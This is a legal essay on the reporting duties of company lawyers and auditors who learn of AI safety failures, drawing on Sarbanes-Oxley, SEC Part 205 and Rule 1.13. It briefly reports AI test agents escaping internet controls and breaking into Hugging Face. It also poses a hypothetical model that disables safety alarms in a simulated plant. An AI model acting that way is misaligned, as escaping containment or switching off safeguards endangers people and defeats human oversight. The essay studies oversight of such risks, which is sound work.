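# Duties of lawyers and auditors who learn of AI safety failures

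## Lawyers and auditors as checks on company wrongdoing

Companies pay lawyers to advise them on the law and auditors to check their accounts. Both see the company's conduct up close, and both have duties that can conflict with the wishes of its managers. In some circumstances, a lawyer or auditor who finds wrongdoing must report it to senior management, then to the board of directors and, more rarely, to a public authority. Legislators and professional bodies wrote these duties mostly with financial fraud in mind. Whether they also cover an AI company that learns one of its models is dangerous is a newer question. It matters most in the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters.

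### What each profession does, and for whom

Some company lawyers are employees. The most senior of them, usually called the general counsel or chief legal officer, works alongside the chief executive and often sits in on board meetings. Other lawyers belong to outside firms, which the company hires for particular jobs such as a share offering, a lawsuit or an internal investigation. In both cases the client is the company, not the executive the lawyer deals with. This is awkward in practice because a company can give instructions only through people, and those people may be the ones misbehaving. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices what companies tell investors, has emphasized that the lawyer's client is the company. One of its commissioners, Harvey Goldschmid, called the lawyer "a guardian with independent professional responsibilities, including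 a responsibility for protecting the institution", as Sudnik reported in *Dealing with the SEC's 'Up-the-Ladder' Reporting Requirements* (2005).

Lawyers tend to hear of trouble early because managers ask for advice before they act. Much of what a technology company does also ends up in documents that lawyers read first, such as press releases, customer contracts and letters to regulators. There is some evidence that AI safety decisions also go through lawyers. AI Directory reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about one such decision in the trial of Musk v. Altman. She said the chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed that the legal team saw no need to send a new model to the company's deployment safety board, an internal group that checks models before release. She said she then asked Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer at the time, found that his account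 did not match Altman's, and made sure the board reviewed the model anyway. This is one witness's sworn allegation, but if it is roughly right, people at OpenAI thought the lawyers had a say in which models got a safety review.

A financial auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines a company's yearly financial statements and publishes an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. People also use the word "audit" for tests of AI models, but the outside evaluators who run those tests belong to a different trade, with different rules if it has any. Financial auditors have no particular skill in machine learning and little reason to look inside a model. They do read board minutes and large contracts, ask about lawsuits, and judge whether the accounts allow enough for possible losses. A product that could hurt people could cause such losses, so an auditor may learn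 of it as a financial matter.

In *United States v. Arthur Young Company* (1984), the Supreme Court decided that the law did not shield papers an auditor prepares during a regular audit. The accounting firm Arthur Young had audited an oil company and written up its own view of the extra tax the client might owe, and the tax authorities demanded the papers. The Court's reasoning, in the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, rests on the difference between lawyers and auditors. A lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and advocate, whose job is to put the client's case in the best light. An auditor certifies reports that the public will rely on, and so takes on a responsibility to investors and creditors that goes beyond the engagement with the client.

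### Confidentiality and privilege

People often confuse two separate rules about lawyers and secrets. Confidentiality, a rule of professional conduct, forbids a lawyer to disclose information about a client's affairs, whatever its source, unless the client agrees or an exception applies. Privilege, a rule of evidence, lets the client refuse to hand over private communications with a lawyer about legal advice, even when a court or an agency asks for them. Privilege covers the communication but not the facts behind it, so a developer cannot withhold its test results just because it emailed them to a lawyer, though it can usually withhold the lawyer's reply. Privilege belongs to the company, so the people in charge of the company decide whether to waive it.

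Neither rule prevents *reporting up*, which means taking a concern to higher authority inside the company and ultimately to the board, which is part of the client. The rules become a problem for *reporting out* to a regulator, a potential victim or the public.

Auditors owe their clients confidentiality too, but federal law gives them no privilege. The Supreme Court said so in *Couch v. United States* (1973), and in *Arthur Young* it refused to let a lower court create a partial substitute. Company lawyers are therefore guarded with auditors, because in most courts a company that shows its auditor a privileged memo gives up the privilege. So a lawyer who has read an alarming test report has a professional reason not to discuss it with the auditor.

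### Gatekeepers

Most academic writing on these duties goes back to the law professor Reinier Kraakman. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), he asked when the law should punish people who could have prevented misconduct but neither committed it nor stood to gain most from it. The article concentrates on what he named gatekeeper liability, which falls on "private parties who are able to disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers". For example, a company that wants to sell shares using false accounts needs an auditor to approve the accounts and lawyers to prepare the offering. If they refuse, the fraud stalls without an investigator having to discover it first.

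The word "gatekeeper" has since widened to include professionals who stop misconduct by reporting it, the sense that fits reporting duties. It also includes the company's own employees. *From the Regulatory Abyss* (2016) counts in-house lawyers and accountants as gatekeepers alongside outside ones. It criticizes the Uniform Securities Act, a template for state securities laws, for treating the two groups unequally, because investors suing under it can hold the insiders liable but not the outside firms.

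Kraakman wanted the law to require gatekeepers to help prevent wrongdoing only under four conditions, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*.

1. There must be "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter". If fines and prison already frighten the wrongdoers enough, nobody needs to draft in their accountants.
2. Private incentives to guard the gate must be "missing or inadequate". An accounting firm with a name to lose may police its clients unprompted, in which case a legal duty adds little.
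3. The gatekeepers must be people "who can and will prevent misconduct reliably", whatever the wrongdoer would like and whoever else the wrongdoer could hire.
4. Legal rules must be able to make gatekeepers look for misconduct "at reasonable cost".

Kraakman also considered the burdens on innocent people, chiefly the friction that a policing duty adds to an otherwise useful relationship. This is the usual objection to reporting rules for lawyers. A client who thinks the lawyer might report them will disclose less, and a lawyer who doesn't know about wrongdoing can neither report it nor talk the client out of it.

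Zittrain explains Kraakman's names for the different ways gatekeepers work. A bouncer turns away customers who fail a simple test. A chaperone knows the client well and steers its behaviour over a long relationship. A whistleblower alerts the authorities. Lawyers and accountants are natural chaperones, since they learn their clients' businesses and know the rules that apply to them. A duty to report out requires them to become whistleblowers once chaperoning has failed, an idea that many of them, unsurprisingly, dislike.

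For an AI developer, Kraakman's third condition looks the weakest. A company with publicly traded shares needs an auditor's opinion on its yearly accounts, but it can release a model without one. A lawyer can refuse to approve a release statement, but managers can then overrule the lawyer, find another, or publish a shorter statement. Refusal therefore has much less force here than in a share offering, which is a reason to care about reporting. A more basic difficulty is that all four conditions concern misconduct, by which Kraakman meant breaking rules, so anyone who wants gatekeepers to act on a danger that breaks no rule needs a different argument.

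*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) points out that the law already punishes guilty individuals and companies directly. Adding gatekeeper liability to those penalties is justified only if it deters wrongdoing at a lower cost than the alternatives, which depends on many conditions that are hard to establish. This criticism applies to holding gatekeepers liable for their clients' wrongdoing. A duty only to report costs less and probably needs less justification, but its defenders still have to show that reports prevent some harm that ordinary enforcement would miss.

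### Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress put a reporting duty on lawyers after lawyers and auditors failed to prevent a wave of American corporate scandals that peaked between late 2001 and the end of 2002. In a few of them, insiders looted the company. Most were what Fox, in *Gatekeeper Failures*, calls financial scandals, in which a company props up its share price by misleading investors about how much money it will make. The two biggest were Enron and WorldCom. Enron, an energy trader in Houston, kept debts out of its accounts by putting them in partnerships it had created, and went bankrupt in December 2001. WorldCom, a telephone company, booked billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments and went bankrupt in July 2002. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had audited both.

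The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on July 30, 2002, nine days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy. Much of it deals with executives and auditors, and it introduced harsher penalties and a new system for regulating audit firms. Auditors of public companies had already been subject to a reporting statute, Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, since 1995. Section 307 of Sarbanes-Oxley deals with lawyers. In *Legal and Ethical Duties of Lawyers After Sarbanes-Oxley*, Koniak, Cohen and Cramton (2004) recall that the public had paid little attention to what the fraudulent companies' lawyers had been doing, and that even careful observers did not expect the section.

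In Section 307, Congress ordered the SEC to set minimum standards of conduct for lawyers who practise before it. One standard, which Congress specified, requires a lawyer with evidence of a material violation of securities law, or of a breach of fiduciary duty (the duty of directors and officers to act loyally and carefully for the company), to report it up the company's chain of command, if necessary to the board or its audit committee. The audit committee is a small group of directors who hire the auditor and oversee its work. Its members are independent of management, so it is the obvious place to take a complaint about the chief executive.

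The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for lawyers, lobbied against all this. It argued that states regulate lawyers and could be trusted to deal with the problem. Its own record weakened this argument. According to Koniak and colleagues, in 1974 the ABA dropped a requirement in its model code that lawyers disclose certain client frauds, and required silence instead. Its House of Delegates then rejected a series of proposals to loosen the rule, the last in August 2001, a few months before Enron's frauds came out. In February 2002, after Enron had gone bankrupt, it left the rule unchanged.

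The states were less strict than the ABA. By 2002 most of them allowed a lawyer to disclose some client frauds, particularly where the client had used the lawyer's services to commit them. But they did not enforce their ethics rules against large firms. Koniak and colleagues knew of only a few cases in which a state bar had disciplined a big-firm securities lawyer who did not already have a criminal conviction. They are partisans in this dispute, and they relied on the cases they knew of rather than a full count. The ABA's votes are on the record, though, and largely explain why Congress stopped waiting.

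The SEC published its draft in November 2002 and went further than Congress had required. In certain situations, a lawyer would have had to resign and notify the SEC of the resignation, a step known as noisy withdrawal. Law firms and bar associations sent many objections, and the Conference of Chief Justices, which represents the heads of the state courts, also objected. The SEC adopted the final rule, known as Part 205, on January 29, 2003. It kept the duty to report up but dropped mandatory noisy withdrawal, and it took effect that August.

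### AI safety failures, and an invented example

All of these rules grew out of false accounts and cheated shareholders, whereas an AI safety failure is a dangerous behaviour in a model, a missing or broken safeguard, or a serious incident that the developer knows about or should know about. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in followed early signals that OpenAI later conceded could have triggered an earlier response. A safety failure is defined by the danger it poses, so some failures will also be legal violations and many may not be.

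In the following hypothetical case, small changes to the facts would change the legal answer. A developer is about to release a new model. Its engineers tested the model by having it run a simulated chemical plant, and in some tests it switched off alarms that were slowing production. Management has seen the results and wants to release the model anyway. A lawyer reviewing the release statement asks for the test report behind it and learns of the results. An auditor comes across the same results while reviewing what the company might owe to people its products injure.

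In version A, the company's public safety statement is false. It tells customers and investors that testing found no dangerous behaviour.

In version B, no statement is false, because the company has said nothing about the tests. But management never told the board.

In version C, the board has read and understood the report and approved the release, and nobody has broken any law. The developer's own staff estimate a 2 percent chance of an accident that kills 500 people, which gives an expected toll of ten deaths.

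Version A looks most like the cases Congress had in mind in 2002, because it involves a lie that people may have relied on. In version B, the lawyer can still report to the directors, who do not yet know. In version C, reporting up would achieve nothing more, and confidentiality is an obstacle to telling anyone outside the company. The auditor may have no objection to the accounts, because American accounting rules require a company to record a loss of this kind only once it is probable. A 2 percent chance is far from probable, even if many people could die.

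## How a company's lawyers must report inside the company

Two sets of American rules require lawyers to report up within the company. Part 205, the federal rule, applies to lawyers who do securities work for certain companies. The states have their own reporting rules, most of them modeled on Rule 1.13(b) of the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The state rules apply to many more lawyers, but a lawyer has to be surer of the facts before they require action.

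### Which AI developers fall under Part 205

Part 205 applies only to lawyers for an "issuer". The SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003), the text of Part 205, defines the term more narrowly than its ordinary meaning of anyone who issues shares or bonds. A company is an issuer if it has securities registered with the SEC, as companies on American stock exchanges must, or if it must file regular reports with the SEC because of an earlier public sale. It is also an issuer while it has a pending registration statement, the document a company needs to file before selling securities to the public. A subsidiary counts too when the lawyer works for it on the parent's behalf or for the parent's benefit.

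Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have traded on American exchanges for years, so they are issuers. Google DeepMind is not listed, but Alphabet controls it, and DeepMind's lawyers can come under the rule when they do work for Alphabet. SpaceX, which took over the AI developer xAI in early 2026, went public that June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

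Anthropic also became an issuer in the autumn by filing a registration statement, which it announced on October 26 (Anthropic, 2026). Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, after an offering that CBS News described as the largest in history, at $81.3 billion. The lawyers who do its securities work now have a federal duty to report up, which they probably did not have in September.

It is unclear whether these duties apply to OpenAI's lawyers, because that depends on whether a company that has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC "has filed" one. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had submitted such a draft (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). No share sale has followed. Altman called this an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window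 has been pushed to 2027*), and in November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

The SEC's staff think a company that has only submitted a draft has not filed a registration statement. *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), their guidance for companies too large to count as "emerging growth companies", states that submitting a draft "is not a filing of a registration statement". That answer was about when the filing fee is due. The staff also said that a draft does not count as a filing when deciding whether a company may start offering its shares, and they had given both answers for smaller companies in the SEC's *Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act Frequently Asked Questions* (2015). Neither document mentions Sarbanes-Oxley, and the staff warn in both that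 the Commission itself has not approved the answers.

An unsigned practitioner's note on JD Supra argues that a confidential submission does not bring a company under Sarbanes-Oxley, because the Act applies only to companies that have filed. The note concerns emerging growth companies, and OpenAI earns far too much to be one. But the argument depends on the word "filed", which also appears in Part 205's definition of an issuer, so OpenAI is very probably not an issuer yet. It will become one when it files publicly, which it must do at least 15 days before it begins its road show, the round of meetings at which a company markets its shares.

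As a result, lawyers at two rival developers with similar products and similar dangers have different federal duties because only one of the companies has sold shares to the public. This distinction made sense to Congress, which wrote Section 307 to protect investors, but it is arbitrary as a way of addressing what the models might do.

### Which lawyers fall under it

Part 205 applies to lawyers "appearing and practicing before the Commission", which mostly means paperwork. A lawyer does this by dealing with the SEC on a company's behalf, even by email, or by representing the company in an SEC investigation. Giving securities-law advice about a document also counts if the lawyer has notice that the document will go to the SEC, and so does advising on whether securities law requires the company to submit something. The person must be acting as the company's lawyer, so the rule doesn't cover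 a head of policy who has a law licence but isn't acting in that role.

The SEC's draft definition was broader. The ABA objected that it would catch lawyers who had only reviewed a small part of a filing. A group of 50 academics supported a broad definition because a narrow one would let managers avoid reports by keeping lawyers' names off filings. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003), which accompanied the final rule, explains that a lawyer who drafts a contract does not come under Part 205 just because the company later attaches the contract to a filing. The lawyer must have had notice that the contract would go to the SEC.

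A product-safety lawyer at an AI developer might check the statement that accompanies a new model, negotiate access for outside evaluators, and advise on state AI laws and the risk of injury claims. None of this is securities advice, so the lawyer most likely to read an alarming test report may have no duty under Part 205.

That could change if the same lawyer also helps write the passages on model risk in the annual report and advises on what securities law requires them to contain. When the SEC discussed lawyers at subsidiaries, it gave preparing part of the parent's disclosure document as an example of work the rule covers. The rule also covers a lawyer whom the company asks to investigate someone else's report.

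The rule is unclear about whether lawyers who do a little securities work must report a problem they learn of while doing other work. Its provision for junior lawyers covers evidence they find while appearing and practising before the SEC, but the main reporting duty has no such clear limit. A careful lawyer would probably report in either case, since reporting inside the company breaches no confidence.

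The rule almost certainly covers the general counsel of a listed company, because anyone who supervises a lawyer appearing before the SEC also counts as appearing before it. So a product lawyer with no federal duty can still take the test report to someone who has one.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Part 205's treatment of foreign lawyers also matters. An English solicitor is not covered if they do not advise on American law and handle SEC matters only incidentally or only in consultation with an American lawyer. A foreign lawyer who is covered need not follow the rule where foreign law forbids compliance.

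### How strong the evidence must be

A company's lawyer must report inside the company on becoming aware of "evidence of a material violation". A material violation is a serious enough breach of securities law, fiduciary duty or a similar American law. Which AI safety failures qualify is a separate question. The SEC requires the evidence to be credible and strong enough that it would be unreasonable "for a prudent and competent attorney not to conclude" that a violation is reasonably likely. The violation may have already happened, be happening now or be about to happen.

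The duty to report depends on two thresholds. The first, "reasonably likely", is fairly low. The SEC explained that it means more than a possibility, but not necessarily more likely than not. The second is higher, because the duty arises only if no prudent and competent lawyer could reasonably think the first threshold was unmet.

Suppose "reasonably likely" means a chance of at least 25 percent, though the SEC set no figure. If careful lawyers who read a test report would put the chance of a violation anywhere between 10 and 40 percent, a lawyer could reasonably settle on 10 percent, so nobody would have to report. If the careful estimates ran from 30 to 60 percent, everyone would have to report, including lawyers who thought the company had probably done nothing wrong.

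Nearly all the practising lawyers who commented on the draft wanted the duty to begin only when a lawyer actually believed there was a violation. The SEC refused because that standard would have let a lawyer avoid the duty by not forming a belief. It agreed to judge lawyers by their circumstances at the time, including their skills and experience, the time they had, how well they knew the client and whether they could consult colleagues. It also said that nobody has to report gossip.

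Those allowances make the duty weaker for AI, because Part 205 requires less of lawyers who understand less about their company's models. A lawyer who has worked on several model releases may see why it matters that a model switched off safety alarms, while a lawyer new to the field could reasonably mistake it for an ordinary software bug.

### From the general counsel to the board

A lawyer with such evidence must report it "forthwith" to the chief legal officer, or to the chief legal officer and the chief executive together. A phone call is enough. The draft rule would have made lawyers document their reports and the company's responses. The SEC thought people would handle reports more carefully if they had to write down their decisions, and that the record would protect the lawyer later. It cited a law firm associate who had written a memo explaining why he was resigning over a client's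 disclosures. When investors later sued over them, the court dismissed him from the case because the memo proved he had taken no part in the fraud. Almost all commenters opposed the requirement, arguing that managers would be less candid with a lawyer who was taking notes, and the SEC dropped it. A sensible lawyer will keep a record anyway, and Part 205 allows the lawyer to use it in a dispute over whether they complied.

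The chief legal officer must then investigate as far as they reasonably think appropriate. If they find no violation, they must give the reporting lawyer their reasons. Otherwise, they must take all reasonable steps to get the company to adopt an "appropriate response" and tell the lawyer about it.

A response is appropriate if, after hearing it, the reporting lawyer can reasonably believe that there was no violation, or that the company has done what is needed to stop, prevent or remedy one. The chief legal officer's assurance carries some weight but is not enough by itself. The SEC pointed out that otherwise a company could end any report by having its chief legal officer reply, without checking, that there was no violation.

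A company can also respond by having a lawyer review the evidence. It may then carry out the reviewer's recommendations or rely on the reviewer's advice that a lawyer could put forward a "colorable defense" if an agency or a plaintiff brought a case. A colorable defense is an argument that a lawyer may properly make, even if it might not win. It needs some support in the facts, and either in existing law or in a good-faith argument for changing that law.

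This option favors AI developers because courts have interpreted few laws about AI safety. A competent lawyer can usually find a plausible argument that a new law does not apply to a particular model or test. The reporting lawyer's duty then ends, even if the violation is real and the model is still in use. The SEC recognized that a chief legal officer might hire a lawyer just to obtain a weak defense, so the review counts only if the board or a suitable committee consents. This at least makes it hard to hide the matter from every director. The SEC added that no company has a right to use a lawyer to conceal a continuing violation.

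If the lawyer does not get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer must take the evidence to the board's audit committee. If there is no audit committee, the lawyer must take it to another committee made up entirely of directors who are not employees, or to the full board if there is no such committee. A lawyer who reasonably believes that telling the chief legal officer and the chief executive would be futile may go straight to the directors.

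A lawyer who thinks the directors have also failed to respond appropriately must explain why to the chief legal officer, the chief executive and the directors who received the report. Part 205 requires nothing more, since the SEC dropped its noisy withdrawal proposal, but it permits some disclosures to the SEC. A lawyer who believes the company fired them for reporting may tell the board.

A lawyer who ignores these duties risks a civil penalty, a censure or a ban from practising before the SEC. Investors cannot sue under the rule.

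### Junior lawyers and compliance committees

Most lawyers never have to take a report that far. A lawyer who works under another lawyer's direction meets the duty by telling that supervisor, who then has to deal with the matter. Lawyers who work directly under the chief legal officer are the exception and must follow the full procedure. Supervised lawyers may, but do not have to, go further if they reasonably believe that their supervisor has failed to comply.

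This makes sense because a junior lawyer may misread the evidence and has the most to lose by going over a supervisor's head. But it also means that the person who read the test report can have no further involvement after one conversation. Each retelling gives someone a chance to soften the account, and the supervisor may understand the model less well than the lawyer who raised the problem.

Part 205 also offers companies an alternative, a qualified legal compliance committee of at least three directors. None of them can be employees, and at least one must be on the audit committee. The audit committee can itself serve as this committee. The board must set the committee up before the report arrives, with written procedures for handling reports in confidence. The committee can vote by majority to start an investigation, hire experts and recommend a response. If the company fails in an important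 way to carry out that response, the committee can notify the SEC.

A lawyer who reports to such a committee has no further duty and does not have to judge the company's response. A chief legal officer can also refer a report to the committee instead of running an inquiry. The SEC encouraged companies to form these committees, but said in 2003 that it did not know how many would.

For AI safety failures, the committee has an advantage. Suppose a company responds to a report by retraining its model and announcing that the dangerous behaviour has gone. Under the ordinary procedure, a lawyer has to decide whether it is reasonable to believe this, which few lawyers are able to do. A committee can hire engineers to test the model again. However, the lawyer who raised the concern may lose track of it. The committee can also write to the SEC, but it can't order the company to do anything. The SEC's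 draft would have let it direct the company's response, but commenters objected that a committee should not be able to compel the board.

### The state rules

Rule 1.13(b) applies to a lawyer for any organization, even if its shares don't trade publicly or the lawyer does no securities work. It therefore covers OpenAI's lawyers and the product-safety lawyers whom Part 205 does not. The rule requires action when a lawyer *knows* that someone in the organization is breaking a legal duty to it, or is breaking a law in a way that others could reasonably attribute to the organization. The matter must relate to the lawyer's work, and the violation must be likely to cause the organization substantial injury.

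"Knows" means actual knowledge, although a disciplinary body can infer it from the circumstances, and under an official comment a lawyer cannot ignore the obvious. On the natural reading, the lawyer must know both what the manager is doing and that it is unlawful. Practising lawyers asked the SEC for a standard close to this one in 2002, but the SEC did not adopt it.

The injury must be to the *organization*. A dangerous model may injure its developer through lawsuits, fines or lost customers, and then the rule can apply. Harm to other people counts only if it also injures the company in some such way. If victims could never trace an accident to the model that caused it, the developer might suffer no injury.

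Even when all these conditions hold, the lawyer keeps some discretion. The lawyer must do what is reasonably necessary in the organization's best interest. That includes referring the matter to higher authority, and if warranted to the highest authority that can act for the organization, unless the lawyer reasonably believes that the organization's best interest does not require it. For example, the lawyer may not need to refer the matter if a manager misunderstood the law and changes course after hearing the lawyer's advice.

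California's version matters most here, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and Google and Meta have theirs nearby. The lawyer must still know what the manager is doing, but the duty applies if the lawyer *reasonably should know* that the conduct is unlawful and likely to injure the organization substantially. A California lawyer who knows that managers withheld test results therefore cannot escape the duty by failing to consider whether that was legal. California's version also uses the phrase "best lawful interest", so profit from breaking the law does not count toward the organization's interest.

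| | Part 205 | Model Rule 1.13(b) | California Rule 1.13(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | An issuer | Any organization | Any organization |
| Lawyer's work | SEC matters | Any legal work for the client | Any legal work for the client |
| Certainty needed | Credible evidence that a violation is reasonably likely | Knowledge of the conduct and of the violation | Knowledge of the conduct; the lawyer knows or should know that it is a violation |
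| Injury needed | No separate test, but the violation must be material | Likely substantial injury to the organization | Likely substantial injury to the organization |
| Discretion not to refer the matter | None for the first report | Yes, if the organization's best interest does not require it | Yes, if its best lawful interest does not require it |
| Last stop | Audit committee or board | Highest authority that can act for the organization | Highest authority that can act for the organization |

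All these duties depend on a violation. Where there is none, an official comment to Rule 1.13 leaves decisions about policy and operations to the organization's managers, "including ones entailing serious risk". The SEC similarly wrote in 2003 that a company's management chooses the objectives its lawyer must pursue, even unwise ones, as long as they are neither illegal nor unethical.

Under another comment to Rule 1.13, a lawyer who has no duty to report may still raise an important matter with the client, including with its highest authority, if the lawyer reasonably thinks this serves the organization's best interest. Model Rule 2.1, on the lawyer's role as adviser, requires lawyers to exercise independent judgment and give candid advice, and permits them to refer to moral, economic, social and political considerations. So a lawyer may tell managers that a release is lawful but would be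 wrong. California puts the permission to raise such considerations in a comment instead of the rule itself, with much the same effect.

The weakness of Rule 2.1 is that lawyers "may" raise moral considerations but do not have to. A lawyer who confirms that a release is legal, and does not mention that it might kill people, has probably complied with the rule. It seems a waste to make moral advice optional, because the lawyer may be the only person involved whose professional rules call for independent judgment. One could defend the rule on the ground that clients hire lawyers for their legal knowledge and that lawyers have no special authority on morals.

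### Boards that answer to a foundation or a trust

In most companies the highest authority is the board of directors. Shareholders elect the directors but do not manage the business. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the board directs a corporation's affairs unless its charter or a statute provides otherwise. Both developers have added another body with power over the board, which raises the question of whether a lawyer can or should report to that body.

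In 2023 Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave it special shares that let the trustees elect directors, under a plan that would eventually let them choose a majority. But the trustees don't run the company or approve its releases, so a report would ordinarily go no further than the directors, including those the trustees chose. Part 205 provides that a lawyer who informs an issuer's officers or directors reveals no client confidences, but it has no such provision for the trustees of a shareholder. A lawyer who wrote to them without the company's permission might therefore breach confidentiality.

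OpenAI's structure is a harder case to analyze. Since a reorganization in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has been able to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business. When OpenAI agreed the change with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it also kept a Safety and Security Committee at the Foundation, which can overrule the company's managers to halt the release of a model.

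A lawyer for OpenAI Group could argue that the committee is therefore the highest authority that can act on a dangerous release. Under Rule 1.13(b), "applicable law" determines who that authority is, and according to a comment it is sometimes a body other than the full board. One objection is that the lawyer's client is the company, and the committee belongs to a different legal entity. For release decisions, the argument for the committee seems stronger, because a report is most useful to people who can act on it, but a cautious lawyer would also tell the company's board. The choice matters less when the same people sit on both entities' boards, as most of OpenAI's directors did after the reorganization.

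If OpenAI goes public, Part 205 will make it clearer where the company's lawyers must report. Reports under the rule go to the issuer's own directors, so a report to the Foundation's committee alone would not satisfy it. OpenAI could remove most of the doubt now by giving its lawyers written permission to take safety concerns to that committee.

### Version B under both rules

In version B of the invented case, management has not lied about the test results but has kept them from the board. We assume for now that this silence is a material breach of management's duty to the company.

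Suppose the developer is an issuer. Part 205 may still not apply, because the lawyer found the results while reviewing a release statement for customers, which is not SEC work. Now suppose the lawyer was checking the same statement for inclusion in an SEC filing and reports directly to the general counsel. The test report is credible evidence, and the board papers don't mention it. The lawyer must tell the general counsel at once.

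The general counsel might reply that the results were too preliminary to put before the directors. The lawyer would have to judge whether it is reasonable to believe this. It would be hard to justify believing it if the model had switched off alarms in several tests and the engineers considered the results sound. The company might instead get a committee's consent to hire an outside lawyer, who might then advise that managers have a colorable argument that no law obliged them to pass on individual test results. That advice would end the reporting lawyer's duty, though some directors would already know about the complaint.

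The simplest response is to give the board the report. The assumed breach was keeping the directors uninformed, so informing them mostly cures it. If the general counsel refuses or stalls, the lawyer must go to the audit committee. How long the lawyer can reasonably wait should depend on the release date. If the launch is planned for Friday, a promise to look into the matter next month does not count as a response.

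After that, Part 205 provides little more. The directors may read the report, ask questions and stop the release, or they may approve the release. If approving it breaks no law, the case changes from version B to version C.

Now suppose the developer is private and the lawyer works in California. Part 205 does not apply, but Rule 1.13(b) does, even though the lawyer was working on a statement for customers. The lawyer has read the results and, after asking, knows that management decided not to tell the board. Assuming this was a breach, a reasonable lawyer should recognize it as one. But the rule also requires that substantial injury to the company be "likely", which is hard to establish if the engineers think an accident improbable, however many people it might kill. The lawyer could point to other injuries, such as customers leaving once the test results leak, but would have to believe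 that these were likely too.

So the lawyer may have no duty to report even though managers have broken the law and people could die. The lawyer is free to tell the board anyway, and would be right to, since a board can hardly oversee a danger it doesn't know about. But without a duty to report, the lawyer cannot tell an angry chief executive that the rules left no choice.

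## Which AI safety failures count as violations

Only a breach of law or duty triggers a lawyer's reporting duties, so a company's lawyer who learns of a dangerous test result must first determine whether it involves such a breach.

### False statements to investors

Securities law forbids a company to mislead investors about a material fact. The SEC left "material" undefined in Part 205 because the word already had an established meaning. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the importance of an event that might never happen depends on how probable it is and how much it would affect the company.

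Suppose the accident in the invented case would cost the developer $20 billion in damages and lost business. If the chance of the accident is 2 percent, the expected loss is $400 million. That is 4 percent of the value of a company worth $10 billion, and its investors would want to know about it. For a company worth $1 trillion, it is 0.04 percent, which is less than the share price moves on an ordinary day. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but what matters under securities law is the danger to investors' money.

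However, courts also consider factors other than the numbers. In version A, the test report contradicts what management told investors. Investors may care that their managers lie, or may have bought the shares because of the company's reputation for safety. Management's statement is also specific enough to be false, whereas courts usually dismiss claims such as "safety is our highest priority" as too vague for anyone to rely on.

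Silence is harder to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that saying nothing does not violate the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. A company violates that part by telling a half-truth, which is a statement made misleading by what it leaves out. Version B, where the company said nothing about the tests, may therefore break no securities law. A company selling shares to the public can leave out less, because its registration statement must include certain facts.

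Listed companies can easily tell half-truths in the risk disclosures they publish. In 2018 Google found a software flaw that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. According to shareholders who later sued its parent, Alphabet, Google's legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators, and executives decided not to disclose the flaw. Alphabet then told investors that the risks it had described earlier had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the case proceed, because readers warned that something could happen may assume that it hasn't happened yet. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. An AI developer takes the same legal risk if it warns investors that its models "may" act dangerously when it knows that they already have.

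Few cases concern AI safety claims in particular, and the closest are about self-driving cars. Tesla shareholders alleged that the company had exaggerated the safety of its driver-assistance software, but a federal judge in California dismissed their complaint in 2024, partly because some of the statements were forecasts. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the federal road safety agency. It later admitted to submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. A law firm's review found that more than 100 employees, including some in the legal department, had known about the dragging before Cruise first met the agency. The false report went to a regulator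 instead of investors, but a lawyer in version A would face roughly the same situation.

### Boards that fail to oversee safety

The SEC defined breach of fiduciary duty broadly in Part 205, to include nonfeasance (failing to do what a duty requires) and abdication (giving the duty up altogether). A board's failure ever to ask whether its models are safe could count as either. But the breach must be one that a statute or the courts already recognize, and for most large American companies those courts are Delaware's.

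The leading case is *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million to settle accusations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients, and shareholders blamed the directors. The judge thought the directors had done nothing wrong, but wrote that a board must try in good faith to ensure that important information reaches it. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable only if they never set up any system for getting information, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. For this kind of claim, the directors must have known that they were not doing their job, so carelessness is not enough.

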